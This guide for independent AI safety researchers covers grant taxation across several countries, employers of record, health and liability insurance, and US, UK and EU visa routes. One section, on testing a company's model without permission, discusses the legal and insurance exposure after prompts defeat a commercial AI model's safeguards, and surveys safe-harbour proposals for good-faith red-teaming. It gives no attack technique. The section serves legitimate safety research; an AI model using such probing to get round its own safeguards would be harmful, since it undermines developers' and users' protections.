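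Foreigners who are not US residents generally owe US tax only on income from US sources. A grant's source is normally the country where the payer resides, so any grant from a US charity would count as US income, but the IRS makes an exception for grants to non-residents for activities outside the United States. The source of pay for services is the country where the person does the work. A German researcher who works entirely in Berlin is therefore not subject to US withholding, whether the $100,000 is a grant or a fee. Wenner-Gren applies the rule strictly, exempting a foreign grantee only if all of the funded work takes place outside the United States.

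Researchers use Form W-8BEN to certify to the payer, under penalty of perjury, that they are not a US person. The second part of the form, which causes much of the confusion, is for people who want a lower tax rate under a treaty between their country and the United States. Kyle asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for help for a group of Australians and New Zealanders who had to complete the form before they could collect their travel grants.

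The one reply came from an Irish resident with a US grant for self-study. They read the treaty between Ireland and the United States, rejected the article on students, which covers people who move to the other country to study, and claimed a 0% rate under the article on independent services. The result was probably right, but they may not have needed the treaty. If they studied in Ireland, the grant was not US income, so there was no US tax to reduce. The Kyle group's position depends on where they were travelling, because a trip to a US conference is an activity in the United States.

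If the Berlin researcher spends three months of the year at an office in Berkeley, about a quarter of the grant, or $25,000, becomes US income, and the funder withholds 30% of that, or $7,500. The rate can fall to 14%, or $3,500, for a grantee on a student or exchange visa, but only if the grant comes from certain kinds of organisation or is connected with a qualifying scholarship, according to the IRS's *Withholding federal income tax on scholarships, fellowships and grants*. A tax treaty may reduce the rate further. The researcher claims treaty relief on Form W-8BEN for a fellowship and on Form 8233 for contract work, according to the IRS's *Federal income tax withholding and reporting*.

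Tax treaties can also end or be suspended. The United States ended its treaty with Hungary, so payers have had to withhold the full 30% on Hungarians' US income since January 2024. It suspended most of its treaty with Russia in August 2024.

Americans who move abroad have the opposite problem, because they remain subject to US tax. In 2025 they could exclude up to $130,000 of foreign earnings from income tax, but the exclusion does not reduce self-employment tax. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule SE (Form 1040)* (2025) list 30 countries whose agreements with the United States prevent double social security taxation, among them Britain, Germany, Sweden, Brazil and Australia. An American contractor in one of these countries generally pays into the local system instead. In New Zealand, which is not on the list, the same person would owe the IRS the full $14,130.

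### Tax where the researcher lives

Researchers outside the US who owe no US tax on a grant may still owe tax at home. Gavin Taylor, a grantee in Brazil, hired a tax lawyer and learned that his grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was exempt from income tax there. Brazilian law exempts research grants that are donations if the results bring the donor no advantage and the money does not pay for services. Taylor's lawyer read the grant agreement as meeting both conditions, since the money had to be spent on research but did not depend on services to the funder. An American grantee would need a similar reading of their agreement to claim the grant as a fellowship.

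Grants like this can be taxable in Australia, contrary to Taylor's guess that they would be tax-free wherever PhD scholarships are. Jay Bailey, another grantee, found in the Australian Taxation Office's conditions that an exempt scholarship must go to a full-time student at a school, college or university. Bailey was studying independently, so the grant was taxable.

Sweden exempts some research stipends from tax, but Linda Linsefors pointed out that the funder has to pay them as a lump sum, not monthly. Quarterly payments, which protect against a failing sponsor, could therefore make the whole grant taxable.

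In Britain, Ben Williamson received three grants from another of EA Funds' programmes as an independent contractor and filed as self-employed. Employment status makes a bigger difference there than in the United States. In the 2025–26 tax year, self-employed people paid 6% National Insurance on the main band of their profits. Employees paid 8% on the same band of earnings, and their employers paid another 15% on earnings above £5,000. Moving from a direct grant to a sponsor's payroll can cost a British researcher thousands of pounds in tax on top of the sponsor's fee. Germany exempts some research stipends from public bodies and charities, provided the recipient owes no particular work in return, but a stipend from an American charity may not qualify.

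EA Funds has offered its grantees tax guides for four countries. It last reviewed the American guide in January 2021, the Canadian one in March 2021, the German one in August 2021, and the British one in August 2019, when the main National Insurance rate for self-employed people in Britain was 9%. EA Funds warns that the guides may be out of date and suggests that applicants who need a tax adviser include the cost in their budget. A researcher abroad should probably do so, because a few hundred dollars of advice could settle whether a $100,000 grant is taxable.

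### Employers of record in practice

A US sponsor that wants to employ a researcher in Stockholm can sign a contract with an employer of record, a company that gives the researcher a Swedish employment contract. Every month the sponsor sends the company the salary, the employer's social contributions and a fee. The company withholds Swedish tax and pays the researcher, while the sponsor supervises the project. Because the company is the legal employer, the contracts also need to transfer ownership of the researcher's code from the company to the sponsor.

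Some US sponsors use a professional employer organisation, which shares the role of employer with them. Raft, for example, runs its payroll and benefits through one called Justworks but is still an employer itself. A professional employer organisation is easy to confuse with an employer of record, which takes on the role of employer alone.

Local law may limit the arrangement. Germany, for instance, generally allows a company to lease a worker to the same client for no more than 18 months, which is long enough for a one-year grant but not for a one-year renewal as well.

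Employers of record commonly charge several hundred dollars a month for each worker. On a $100,000 grant for one year, a fee of $600 a month and the sponsor's 8% leave $84,800 for the salary and the Swedish employer's contribution, which is normally 31.42% of pay. The salary is then about $64,500 before income tax, compared with $85,460 for the same researcher in the United States. If the grant met the conditions for a tax-free stipend, a researcher in Stockholm could instead take the full $100,000 directly and owe no income tax on it. But a year on a stipend generally earns no public pension and does not count towards earnings-based sick pay or parental benefit, so a researcher who plans to have a child soon might still prefer the salary.

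## Health, disability and liability insurance

In Sweden, the choice between a stipend and a salary affects a researcher's sick pay but not their access to a doctor, while in the United States it can affect both.

A research project may need two kinds of insurance. Health, disability and unemployment insurance protect the researcher if they fall ill or lose work. Liability insurance covers legal fees and compensation to other people when someone blames the researcher or the sponsor for a loss. A sponsor can have liability insurance but offer no health plan, so a researcher who hears that the sponsor "is insured" should ask which kind it has.

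### Buying a health plan alone

A US grantee normally buys a plan on a marketplace, a website created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010 for people without employer cover. The buyer estimates next year's income and picks a plan from tiers named after metals. Bronze plans have low premiums but leave the patient with large bills, and gold plans do the reverse. Enrolment for 2027 opened on 1 November in most states. The federal marketplace serves 29 states. According to *Shopping for an ACA Plan This Year?* (Appleby, 2026), buyers who use a broker there must now also give authorisation through a one-time code or link, and may face extra identity checks.

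Outside the enrolment period, people can buy health insurance only after a qualifying event. Losing a job's health plan qualifies and opens a 60-day window, but winning a grant does not qualify. People who leave a larger employer can usually keep its plan for 18 months if they pay the full premium plus 2%. The premium for one person on an employer plan averages $9,804 a year (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*), so keeping the plan would cost about $10,000 a year.

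The usual measure of marketplace prices is the second-cheapest silver plan, called the benchmark plan. For a 40-year-old, it cost an average of $625 a month in 2026, or $7,500 for the year, according to KFF's *Marketplace Average Monthly Benchmark Premiums*. State averages ranged from $401 a month in New Hampshire to $1,299 in Vermont. *ACA marketplace 2027* (Sprung, 2026) reports that benchmark premiums rise another 13% in 2027, which brings the average to about $8,475 a year. In most states, a 27-year-old would pay about $7,000 and a 60-year-old about $18,000. The patient's share of medical bills can reach $12,000 on top of premiums, so a year with high medical bills could cost the 40-year-old about a fifth of the $100,000 grant.

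### Who still gets a subsidy

In 2021, Congress temporarily made marketplace subsidies more generous by removing the income limit and capping the price of a benchmark plan at 8.5% of household income. These enhanced subsidies expired at the end of 2025, after a deal to extend them fell through, according to IBTimes UK's *Affordable Care Act Coverage Crisis Worsens*. The older subsidies remain, but they end abruptly when household income exceeds four times the federal poverty level.

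If the researcher takes the $100,000 directly, has no deductible expenses and is the household's only earner, the household's income is $92,935 after deducting half of the self-employment tax. The table shows what a benchmark plan would then cost in 2027, assuming the adults are 40 and live somewhere with average prices.

| Household | Subsidy stops above | Yearly cost of a benchmark plan |
|---|---|---|
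| One adult | $63,840 | $8,475, with no subsidy |
| Two adults | $86,560 | $16,950, with no subsidy |
| Two adults, one child | $109,280 | About $9,500 |
| Two adults, two children | $132,000 | Less than $9,500 |

The couple without children are $6,375 over the limit. If the researcher puts $6,400 into a pre-tax retirement account, the couple's income falls below the limit, and the plan costs 10.22% of that income, or about $8,840. The contribution saves them more than $8,000 in premiums, and they keep the $6,400 as retirement savings.

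People can also exceed the income limit by accident. The marketplace pays subsidies in advance based on estimated income, and since 2026 anyone whose actual income is above the limit has to repay the whole amount. A second grant that arrives in December could therefore cost a family of three about $12,500.

The expiry of the enhanced subsidies made little difference to the single 40-year-old, because they would have capped premiums at 8.5% of income, or $7,899, more than the average plan cost in 2026. A 60-year-old with the same grant would also have paid $7,899 under the cap and now pays about $18,000.

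### Health plans from sponsors

Employees get health insurance through a plan their employer has chosen. The employer usually pays most of the premium, and the rest comes out of the employee's wages before tax. But under Model A, the employer's share normally comes out of the project's fund, so the researcher's own grant pays for it.

If an employee's sponsor charges 8% and the project pays the average single premium of $9,804, $82,196 remains for salary and payroll tax. That covers a salary of about $76,350, which leaves the researcher $70,514 after payroll tax but before income tax. A self-employed researcher who buys the average benchmark plan at 2026 prices has $78,370 left, also before income tax. The $7,856 difference is mostly the sponsor's fee. The employee's plan costs more, but patients generally pay less out of pocket with employer plans than with silver plans.

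A sponsor's plan can be a poor deal for a family. The average employer premium for family cover reached $28,303 in 2026, of which workers paid $7,471 (Appleby, 2026, *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight*). On those figures, the project would pay the other $20,832, and the full premium would use more than a quarter of the grant. The family of three in the table could buy a benchmark plan for about $9,500. But an affordable offer from an employer usually disqualifies people from the subsidy, so the researcher should compare prices before joining the payroll.

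US law penalises employers with at least 50 full-time staff, or the part-time equivalent, if they don't offer health cover to people who work 30 or more hours a week. Smaller employers can choose whether to offer it. Ashgro, with five people on its US payroll in 2024, was far below the threshold. Rethink Priorities, a much larger employer, includes benefits in its service.

Code for Science & Society (CS&S), a general sponsor that uses Model A, runs its payroll through TriNet, a professional employer organisation, and Remote.com, an employer of record. Its staff benefits include paid leave and short-term disability cover, according to CS&S's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*. Firms like TriNet pool the staff of many small employers, which can give a sponsor with few employees access to a large group's health plan. Health cover for employees abroad depends on local law and what the employer of record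 offers.

A researcher who plans to work half-time should ask how many hours a week the health plan requires, because 20 may not be enough. US employers can also make new staff wait up to 90 days for health cover, which is about a quarter of the term of a one-year grant. Contractors paid by a sponsor usually get no health plan, and neither do Model C grantees.

### Countries with public health care

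A researcher who lives in Britain can use the National Health Service whether the $100,000 arrives as a grant or a salary. Taxes fund the service, so the researcher pays no premium and keeps access if the grant ends. An American grantee has to pay for health insurance, which is their largest insurance bill.

Not all public systems are this favorable to the self-employed. In Germany's statutory health insurance, employees split the contribution with their employer, but a self-employed researcher generally pays both halves. On a good income, that can be roughly €1,000 a month, more than the average American benchmark premium.

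Free medical treatment in Britain does not replace income lost to illness. Employees who fall ill get statutory sick pay from their employer, at a low weekly rate. A self-employed researcher can claim only a state benefit, which depends on past National Insurance contributions.

### Illness and unemployment

Disability insurance replaces part of a person's income, often around 60%, when illness or injury stops them from working. Long-term policies commonly cost 1% to 3% of the income they protect, so a researcher earning $100,000 a year might pay $1,000 to $3,000 annually. Payments usually start after a waiting period, often 90 days, so the researcher needs enough savings to cover that time.

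Grantees in their first months of self-employment can find disability insurance hard to buy, because insurers base the benefit on past income and often want tax returns as proof. People who plan to leave a job for a grant would do better to apply for a policy while they are still getting payslips. River, one of the people who replied to Wagner, had been self-employed for years without a policy.

The US government also pays disability benefits through Social Security, but only to people who can't do any substantial work and whose condition is expected to last at least a year or end in death. Applicants over 30 generally need to have paid into the system for about five of the previous ten years. Researchers who treat their grants as fellowships that are free of self-employment tax don't pay into the system on that income. Doing this for more than five years may save them tens of thousands of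 dollars but make them ineligible for disability benefits.

Unemployment insurance is one of the few benefits that a grantee can't easily buy. A sponsor's employee can usually claim it if their job ends because the grant has run out, unless the sponsor is a small charity exempt under state law. California has long paid at most $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. That is about six weeks' worth of the $100,000 grant, and a grantee could get the same protection by saving $975 a month for a year.

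US charities may repay the state for unemployment benefits given to their former workers instead of paying a regular unemployment tax. A sponsor that has chosen this option may want to hold back part of a project's fund to cover these benefits until the researcher finds another job.

### Liability policies

CS&S's fee pays for seven kinds of insurance: directors' and officers', errors and omissions, technology liability, crime, international, workers' compensation and general liability. Only workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work, is mainly for the staff. The policies that matter most for research protect against claims made by other people.

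| Policy | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to property and usually libel | A visitor trips over a cable in the sponsor's office |
| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Financial losses blamed on faulty work | A company says a mistaken test result cost it a customer |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims over how the charity's leaders ran it | A donor sues the board over misspent grants |
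| Cyber | Costs of a data breach or an attack on computers | A thief copies the personal details of people in a study |

General liability insurance typically excludes professional work, so it won't cover a dispute over a paper's results. Professional liability policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, fines and obligations the insured took on by contract. A sponsor's projects may also share one coverage limit, so a large claim against one project would leave less cover for the rest.

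Professional and directors' liability policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a researcher finishes work in October, the sponsor closes in December, and a company makes a claim about the work in March, the policy may not cover it unless the sponsor bought an extension for late claims.

A sponsor's policy normally protects its employees when they act within their jobs. It may not protect contractors, and it generally won't protect a Model C grantee, whose work isn't the sponsor's. The Bush Foundation recommends that the sponsorship agreement state who is responsible for maintaining insurance. A researcher can also ask to read the policy, since its exclusions affect coverage more than its title does.

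### Testing a company's model without permission

Suppose the researcher sends thousands of prompts to a commercial AI model and finds some that defeat its safeguards. The company closes the account, and its lawyers write to say that the tests broke the terms of service.

Ordinary liability policies do not cover the loss of an account, even if the loss ends the experiments. If the account belonged to the sponsor, other projects may lose access too.

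It is less clear which insurance would cover the lawyers' letter. General liability insurance is unlikely to apply, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. A professional liability policy might, but the insurer could object that the researcher accepted the terms by contract and broke them on purpose. Some policies pay for a defence until a court finds deliberate wrongdoing, which could save the researcher a lot of money even if the company never sues. Without cover, 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would use $10,000 of the grant.

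Breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't cover people who merely misuse access they already have. A year later the Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under that law, according to CyberScoop. But companies can still sue, and testing whether a model flatters its users may not count as security research.

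Copyright law also prohibits bypassing some digital locks. The US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness, partly because it thought the ban didn't apply to several common techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this reasoning helps researchers who use those techniques, but others may still face liability.

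### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise of legal protection for people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. An open letter supported by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) asked companies to protect such research voluntarily.

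Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, and that some companies suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. A promise not to sue would solve only part of this problem, because researchers who lose their accounts still can't finish their work.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that companies can adopt to protect research whose findings serve mainly to make an AI system or its users safer. It modelled the wording on a 2022 version for ordinary software, which many companies had adopted, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under HackerOne's terms, researchers may not be protected if they withhold findings until someone pays, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competitor.

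The protection covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. If a researcher tests a chatbot that one company built on another's model, the chatbot company's promise doesn't bind the model's developer. HackerOne's launch therefore didn't by itself protect researchers who test the leading models, and they have to check each developer's own policy for the promise.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, can give narrower permission to test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta's bounties cover some factors in catastrophic risk. A bounty authorises only the tests within its scope, so a researcher who runs other tests may be subject to the ordinary terms of service.

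HackerOne defines good faith by what researchers do, not who employs them, so an unaffiliated researcher qualifies on the same terms as a professor. If a company has made no promise covering good-faith research, the researcher can ask it for written permission before testing begins. A researcher employed by a sponsor should show the company's reply to the sponsor, which may have to defend the work, and to the sponsor's insurer.

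## Visas and the right to work

An independent alignment researcher from Canada asked on LessWrong, and then on the Effective Altruism Forum, how independent researchers could get visas to live in the United States or Britain for several years. Canadians can get permission to work in the US more easily than most foreigners, but only if they have a job. The researcher could live in London for two years without a regular job but would need one to stay longer, so the move felt like a gamble. Nobody had answered publicly on LessWrong, but someone had sent a private message suggesting universities. The researcher wondered whether a university would sponsor a visa for someone who brought their own funding.

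A grant rarely gets anyone a visa by itself. Governments usually let foreigners work because an employer has offered them a job, a research institution has agreed to host them, or they have an exceptional record. A $100,000 grant shows that researchers can support themselves, and the funder's decision to award it may count as modest evidence of talent.

The word "sponsor" is confusing because it can mean either a fiscal sponsor or a visa petitioner, which is the employer, agent or host that applies to the immigration authority on a person's behalf. A charity can be a fiscal sponsor for years without ever petitioning for a visa.

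### Employees and guests

The US National Academies fund researchers to work in federal laboratories. These fellows are guests and are not employed by the Academies or the laboratory. According to the National Academies' *Visa Options for International Research Associates/Fellows* (2025), they therefore may not hold an H-1B, O-1, TN or similar employment visa during the fellowship. A salaried employee of the laboratory could hold one of these visas while doing the same experiments.

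National Academies fellows may hold a J-1 exchange visa, a green card or a work permit that isn't tied to a particular employer. Foreign graduates of US universities can use the 12 months of work permission available after a degree. Science graduates can normally extend this by 24 months, but the National Academies don't let fellows use the extension because fellows have no employer.

The same distinction applies to independent researchers. A Model A sponsor employs the researcher, so it can apply for an employment visa. A Model C grantee is in much the same position as the fellows. The Academies' rule covers only their own programmes, and the O-1 is sometimes open to people without an ordinary job. Even so, a researcher who needs a visa should settle their employment status before choosing a sponsor.

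Short visits are sometimes possible without a work visa. US guidance lists independent research among the things a business visitor may do, but business visitors generally can't take a salary from a US source, and their visits last months rather than years. Calling the work voluntary doesn't help much either, because tasks that other people are paid to do require work authorisation, according to Goss Associates' slide deck for MIT, *Immigration Employment Based Options* (2026).

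### The H-1B and its lottery

The H-1B is the standard US visa for professional jobs, and the employer applies for it. The job must require a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and the worker must have one. The visa lasts up to three years, and most people can renew it for a total of six years.

Congress limits most new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, and far more people want them. In 2026 the government replaced the random lottery with one that favours higher pay. A job at the top wage level for its occupation and area gets four entries, and a job at the bottom level gets one. Employers registered in March for jobs starting in October. A researcher who won a one-year grant in May 2026 would have to wait for the March 2027 lottery and, if selected, could start in October 2027, 17 months after the award.

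Universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit or governmental research organisations are "cap-exempt", so they can hire at any time of year without the lottery. Most AI safety sponsors are charities, but a charity isn't automatically a research organisation. To count as one, it previously had to be "primarily engaged" in research. NPZ Law Group describes a proposal to require instead that research be a "fundamental activity", and the government adopted that wording in January 2025. Rethink Priorities and Convergence Analysis, which do their own research, have a good argument under the newer test. A general sponsor that mostly keeps books for other people's projects has a weaker one, although it could point to the research projects it legally owns. People who work for a non-qualifying employer but spend at least half their time on a qualifying institution's research can also be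 exempt, which could suit a researcher based in a university lab.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plans to change the criteria for the exemption. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, notes that the change could affect universities and non-profit research organisations. The plan went to the White House for review on 24 August 2026, but its text was not yet public, according to Espinoza Jaen (2026).

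Pay may also be a problem. An H-1B employer must pay at least the prevailing wage for the occupation and area. With an 8% fee and no health plan, the $100,000 grant supports a salary of about $85,460. If the visa costs $6,000 in filing and lawyers' fees, the salary falls to about $79,900. That could be too low for a computer scientist in the San Francisco Bay Area, though research non-profits may use separate wage data, which tend to be lower. The Labor Department has proposed raising the entry-level minimum from roughly the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), a summary of a report by Congress's research service. A part-time job at the same annual salary might qualify, because the prevailing wage is in effect an hourly rate.

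### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. The fee would equal the entire grant of the researcher in the example. It mainly affected workers who needed to collect a visa abroad. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it didn't apply to extensions or to people already in the United States who stayed there while the government approved their change of status. It had no general exemption for research charities.

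Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). In September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The extension did not lift the court's block, which was still in place when Congress's researchers reported in mid-October.

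Employers therefore don't have to pay the fee for now, but the law firm Fredrikson does not expect the Boston court's final decision until 2027. A different trial court found that the president had the power to impose the fee, and the law firm Littler says that case is before the appeals court in Washington. A sponsor that starts a petition for someone abroad should agree in advance what happens if a court revives the fee halfway through.

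The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add a separate, permanent fee of $103,265 to every petition subject to the annual limit. Comments on the proposal closed on 24 September. The American Institute of Physics notes that universities and non-profit research organisations would be exempt, but Brown University (2026) warns that the fee would still affect recent graduates whose employers are subject to the limit. If both this fee and the narrower exemption came into force, a sponsor that no longer counted as a research organisation would face the lottery and a fee larger than the grant.

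### The Canadian's shortcut

Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN, a visa category under the North American trade agreement. It lasts up to three years at a time and has no lottery. A Canadian can apply at the border with a letter from the employer, who doesn't have to file a petition first.

The job must match one of the treaty's listed professions. The list includes engineers, mathematicians and computer systems analysts, but it was written long before employers advertised for alignment researchers, so the letter has to describe the work accurately and still fit one of the listed professions. The treaty also excludes self-employment, so a grant made directly to the Canadian isn't enough. A Model A sponsor can be the employer if it actually employs and supervises the researcher. This is probably the cheapest way to turn the Canadian's grant into permission to work in the United States.

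### The O-1 for people with a record

The O-1A visa is for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, business and some other fields. There is no annual limit on the number issued. It lasts as long as the planned work needs, up to three years, and can be extended, usually by a year at a time.

An individual can't apply alone, because a US employer or agent must file the petition. Goss Associates note that the rules allow agency and other working relationships besides ordinary employment. Since 2025, US guidance has also explicitly allowed a company owned by the researcher to file. A Model A sponsor can petition as the employer, and a sponsor willing to act as an agent can petition for someone it doesn't employ. A researcher who uses their own company still has to get the grant paid to it, perhaps by having a sponsor hire the company under Model B.

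An O-1A petition must satisfy at least three of eight criteria, unless the researcher has won a major prize. The criteria include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, judging other people's work, press coverage, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. An AI safety researcher might offer papers at leading conferences, letters explaining how other groups used the results, and a record of reviewing. Even if the petition meets this requirement, the officer still decides whether the whole record puts the person near the top of the field. The think tank IFP (2024) has collected O-1A guides for scientists, including one on how officials judge publications.

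Some safety researchers would find a visa petition harder than their reputation suggests. Much of the field's early work appeared on forums rather than in journals, so researchers have to explain to an official why a widely read post is a contribution of major significance. Letters from professors outside the researcher's circle would help more than letters from friends who run grant programmes.

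### The J-1 and a host institution

The J-1 is an exchange visa, and for research it comes closest to what the Canadian had in mind. A programme designated by the State Department issues a form, which the researcher uses to apply for the visa. Canadians need the form but not the visa. The money can come from a grant, and the researcher doesn't have to be an employee.

Research scholars can stay for up to five years, and short-term scholars for six months. Both must carry health insurance that meets set standards, which adds to the cost of a year on a grant. Someone who finishes a research scholar programme may have to wait 24 months before starting another, so it would be unwise to use the category for a three-month visit. Some exchange visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B visa or a green card. This rule applies mainly to people who have government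 funding or come from countries on an official skills list. According to IFP, the United States removed 37 countries from that list in December 2024, including India, which left 45.

An ordinary fiscal sponsor can't issue the form unless it has its own designation, but it can try to work with a university or another designated programme. IFP describes an initiative under which designated programmes place foreign researchers at US companies, so the host needn't always be a university. The host has to vouch for the research, supply a contact and report the researcher's movements to the government, and a busy professor may reasonably decline to do this for a stranger.

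J-1 holders can normally stay for as long as their programme continues ("duration of status"). A rule published in July 2026, and due to take effect that September, would have ended their permission on the end date on their programme form, or after four years if that came sooner. To stay longer, they would have had to ask the government for an extension. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that sued to stop the rule, reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it on 14 September and struck it down on 16 November. The older system remains in force, though the government may appeal. The rule would have had little effect on a researcher with a single one-year grant, but one who renewed every year would have needed permission from both the host and the government each time.

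### Green cards without an employer

Researchers can apply for permanent residence on their own behalf through two routes. The extraordinary ability category, part of EB-1, requires much the same evidence as the O-1A, but the bar is higher in practice. Applicants must meet at least three criteria, and Goss Associates tell them that a typical case meets five or more. The second route is the national interest waiver, part of EB-2, which normally requires a master's degree or its equivalent. Applicants must show that their work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer requirement. AI is on the government's lists of critical technologies, which helps applicants show that their work is important, but they still need evidence that they are well placed to advance it.

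A third category, for outstanding researchers, requires an employer with at least three full-time research staff and a candidate with three years of research experience. A research charity such as Rethink Priorities could plausibly use it, but a small sponsor might not have enough research staff.

A green card suits a grantee better than any temporary visa because the holder can move between grants, sponsors and jobs without asking permission. However, even a smooth case can take longer than the grant lasts. The law also caps employment-based green cards at about 140,000 a year, and people born in any one country can receive no more than 7% of them. A Canadian citizen born in Delhi therefore waits in the Indian queue.

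In May 2026, it became less certain that green card applicants could wait in the United States for a decision. People on temporary visas have long been able to "adjust status", or get a green card without leaving the country. On 21 May, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) issued a memo in which it called this an extraordinary favour and told officers to count an attempt to avoid the process abroad against the applicant. Its spokesman went further, saying that temporary residents would have to go home to apply except in extraordinary circumstances. The memo itself is narrower, as JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026) points out.

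Eight days later, DHS described the memo as a reminder of discretion officers had always had. But some lawyers said officers were already asking applicants why they hadn't applied from abroad, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status* (2026). University professors, unions and immigrants' groups sued over the policy in October. The memo threatens independent researchers' access to a work permit that isn't tied to an employer and that the National Academies accept for their fellowships. People can get this permit while their application to adjust status is pending, but not if they have to apply from abroad.

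### Britain and the European Union

Researchers can apply for Britain's Global Talent visa themselves, without a job, and may be self-employed or live on grants. They usually need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering or, for digital technology, Tech Nation. Applicants may qualify as established leaders or as having exceptional promise. A faster track is open to people on approved research grants, but they also need an approved institution to employ or host them, so a grant from an AI safety fund probably won't be enough on its own.

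In 2025, the application cost £766, plus a health surcharge of £1,035 for each year of the visa. A five-year visa cost £5,941, most of it due at the start. A fiscal sponsor can supply a reference or, if the agreement permits, pay the costs from the project's fund, but it otherwise has no role in the application.

Most other British work visas require a licensed employer. The Skilled Worker visa also has a minimum salary, generally £41,700 since July 2025. The Canadian's idea of a university signing off on an outside grant is possible under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, which lets universities host sponsored researchers for up to two years with funding from elsewhere. The Canadian could also use the Youth Mobility visa, which they seem to have had in mind. Britain has since lengthened it to three years for Canadians aged 18 to 35.

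Most EU countries issue a residence permit for researchers under a 2016 directive, which does not apply in Denmark or Ireland. The researcher signs a hosting agreement with a research organisation in the country. The agreement sets out the project, its length and the researcher's means of support, which can be a grant. The researcher needs a doctorate or a degree that gives access to doctoral study. Some countries require the organisation to have official approval, and national rules differ on whether the host must employ the researcher. A US fiscal sponsor can't sign as the host unless it has a qualifying body in that country, but it can fund a project at a European institute that can.

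| Route | Who applies | What a fiscal sponsor can do |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | US employer | Petition under Model A, without the lottery if it counts as a research organisation |
| TN, for Canadians and Mexicans | The worker, with an employer's letter | Be the employer under Model A |
| O-1A | US employer, agent or the researcher's own company | Petition as employer or agent |
| J-1 | The researcher, with a designated programme's form | Fund the stay, or issue the form if designated |
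| EB-1 extraordinary ability, or national interest waiver | The researcher | Write a letter of support |
| UK Global Talent | The researcher | Write a reference |
| EU researcher permit | Usually the researcher, with a hosting agreement | Fund a project at a qualifying host |

### Who will actually do it

An organization that can legally petition for a visa is little help to a researcher unless it also has the staff and the willingness to do so. Rethink Priorities clearly has both, with 32 successful visa applications, though it hasn't published how many failed. An independent researcher may still struggle to get one of its few places.

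When BERI advertised for its own deputy director, it required US work authorisation and ruled out visa sponsorship. Its policy for projects may differ, but this is discouraging. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, which helps people who stay where they are. A researcher who wants to move should ask Ashgro, and any other small sponsor, whether it has filed a visa petition before.

Fellowships differ in the immigration status they require. In 2025, Anthropic's fellows programme, which pays people to do safety research for several months, told applicants that it couldn't sponsor visas and that they needed permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS has taken many participants from abroad, and has in the past pointed them to business visitor visas or the visa waiver, which fits its view of its stipends as grants for independent research. Visitors can't stay long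 enough for a year's work, but they can produce the papers and get the references that a later application needs.

Sponsors have understandable reasons to refuse. An H-1B petition requires the sponsor to promise a wage, keep records for inspectors and pay a lawyer for someone whose grant may end in a year. The staff time and advice needed for one complicated petition could use up most of an $8,000 fee if the sponsor didn't charge the project separately.

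### When the money runs out

Researchers on work visas can lose the right to stay in the US if they lose their grant. If an H-1B, O-1 or TN holder's job ends early, they normally have up to 60 days, or until their authorized stay expires if that is sooner, to find another employer, change status or leave. If a sponsor matches an O-1 to the dates of a one-year grant, the researcher may get at most ten days after the work finishes. It is safer to request a longer period if the sponsor can honestly show that the project will continue.

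The 60-day grace period after a job ends is much shorter than a funding round like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. A sponsor also can't keep employing an H-1B worker without pay while the next grant application is pending, because the law requires it to pay the promised wage until it ends the job. At $8,333 a month, the sponsor would need $50,000 in reserve to cover a six-month wait. If it ends the job before the H-1B or O-1 expires, it must also offer to pay for the worker's journey home.

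J-1 scholars usually have 30 days to leave after their programme ends, and a host may end it early if the funding stops. Global Talent holders in Britain can stay while they look for more funding, because their visa doesn't depend on a grant or an employer. Under the EU directive, researchers who complete their project can stay at least nine months to look for work or start a business. A researcher who expects gaps between grants may do better in London or Berlin than in Berkeley, even with a smaller grant.

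### The answer for the Canadian

The Canadian can get a visa for either country, but a grant letter probably won't be enough. For the United States, they would look for a Model A sponsor willing to employ them and support a TN. If they have a good publication record, they could also ask a lawyer about an O-1A. Alternatively, if a professor wants to work with them, a university could host them on a J-1 while they support themselves with their own money.

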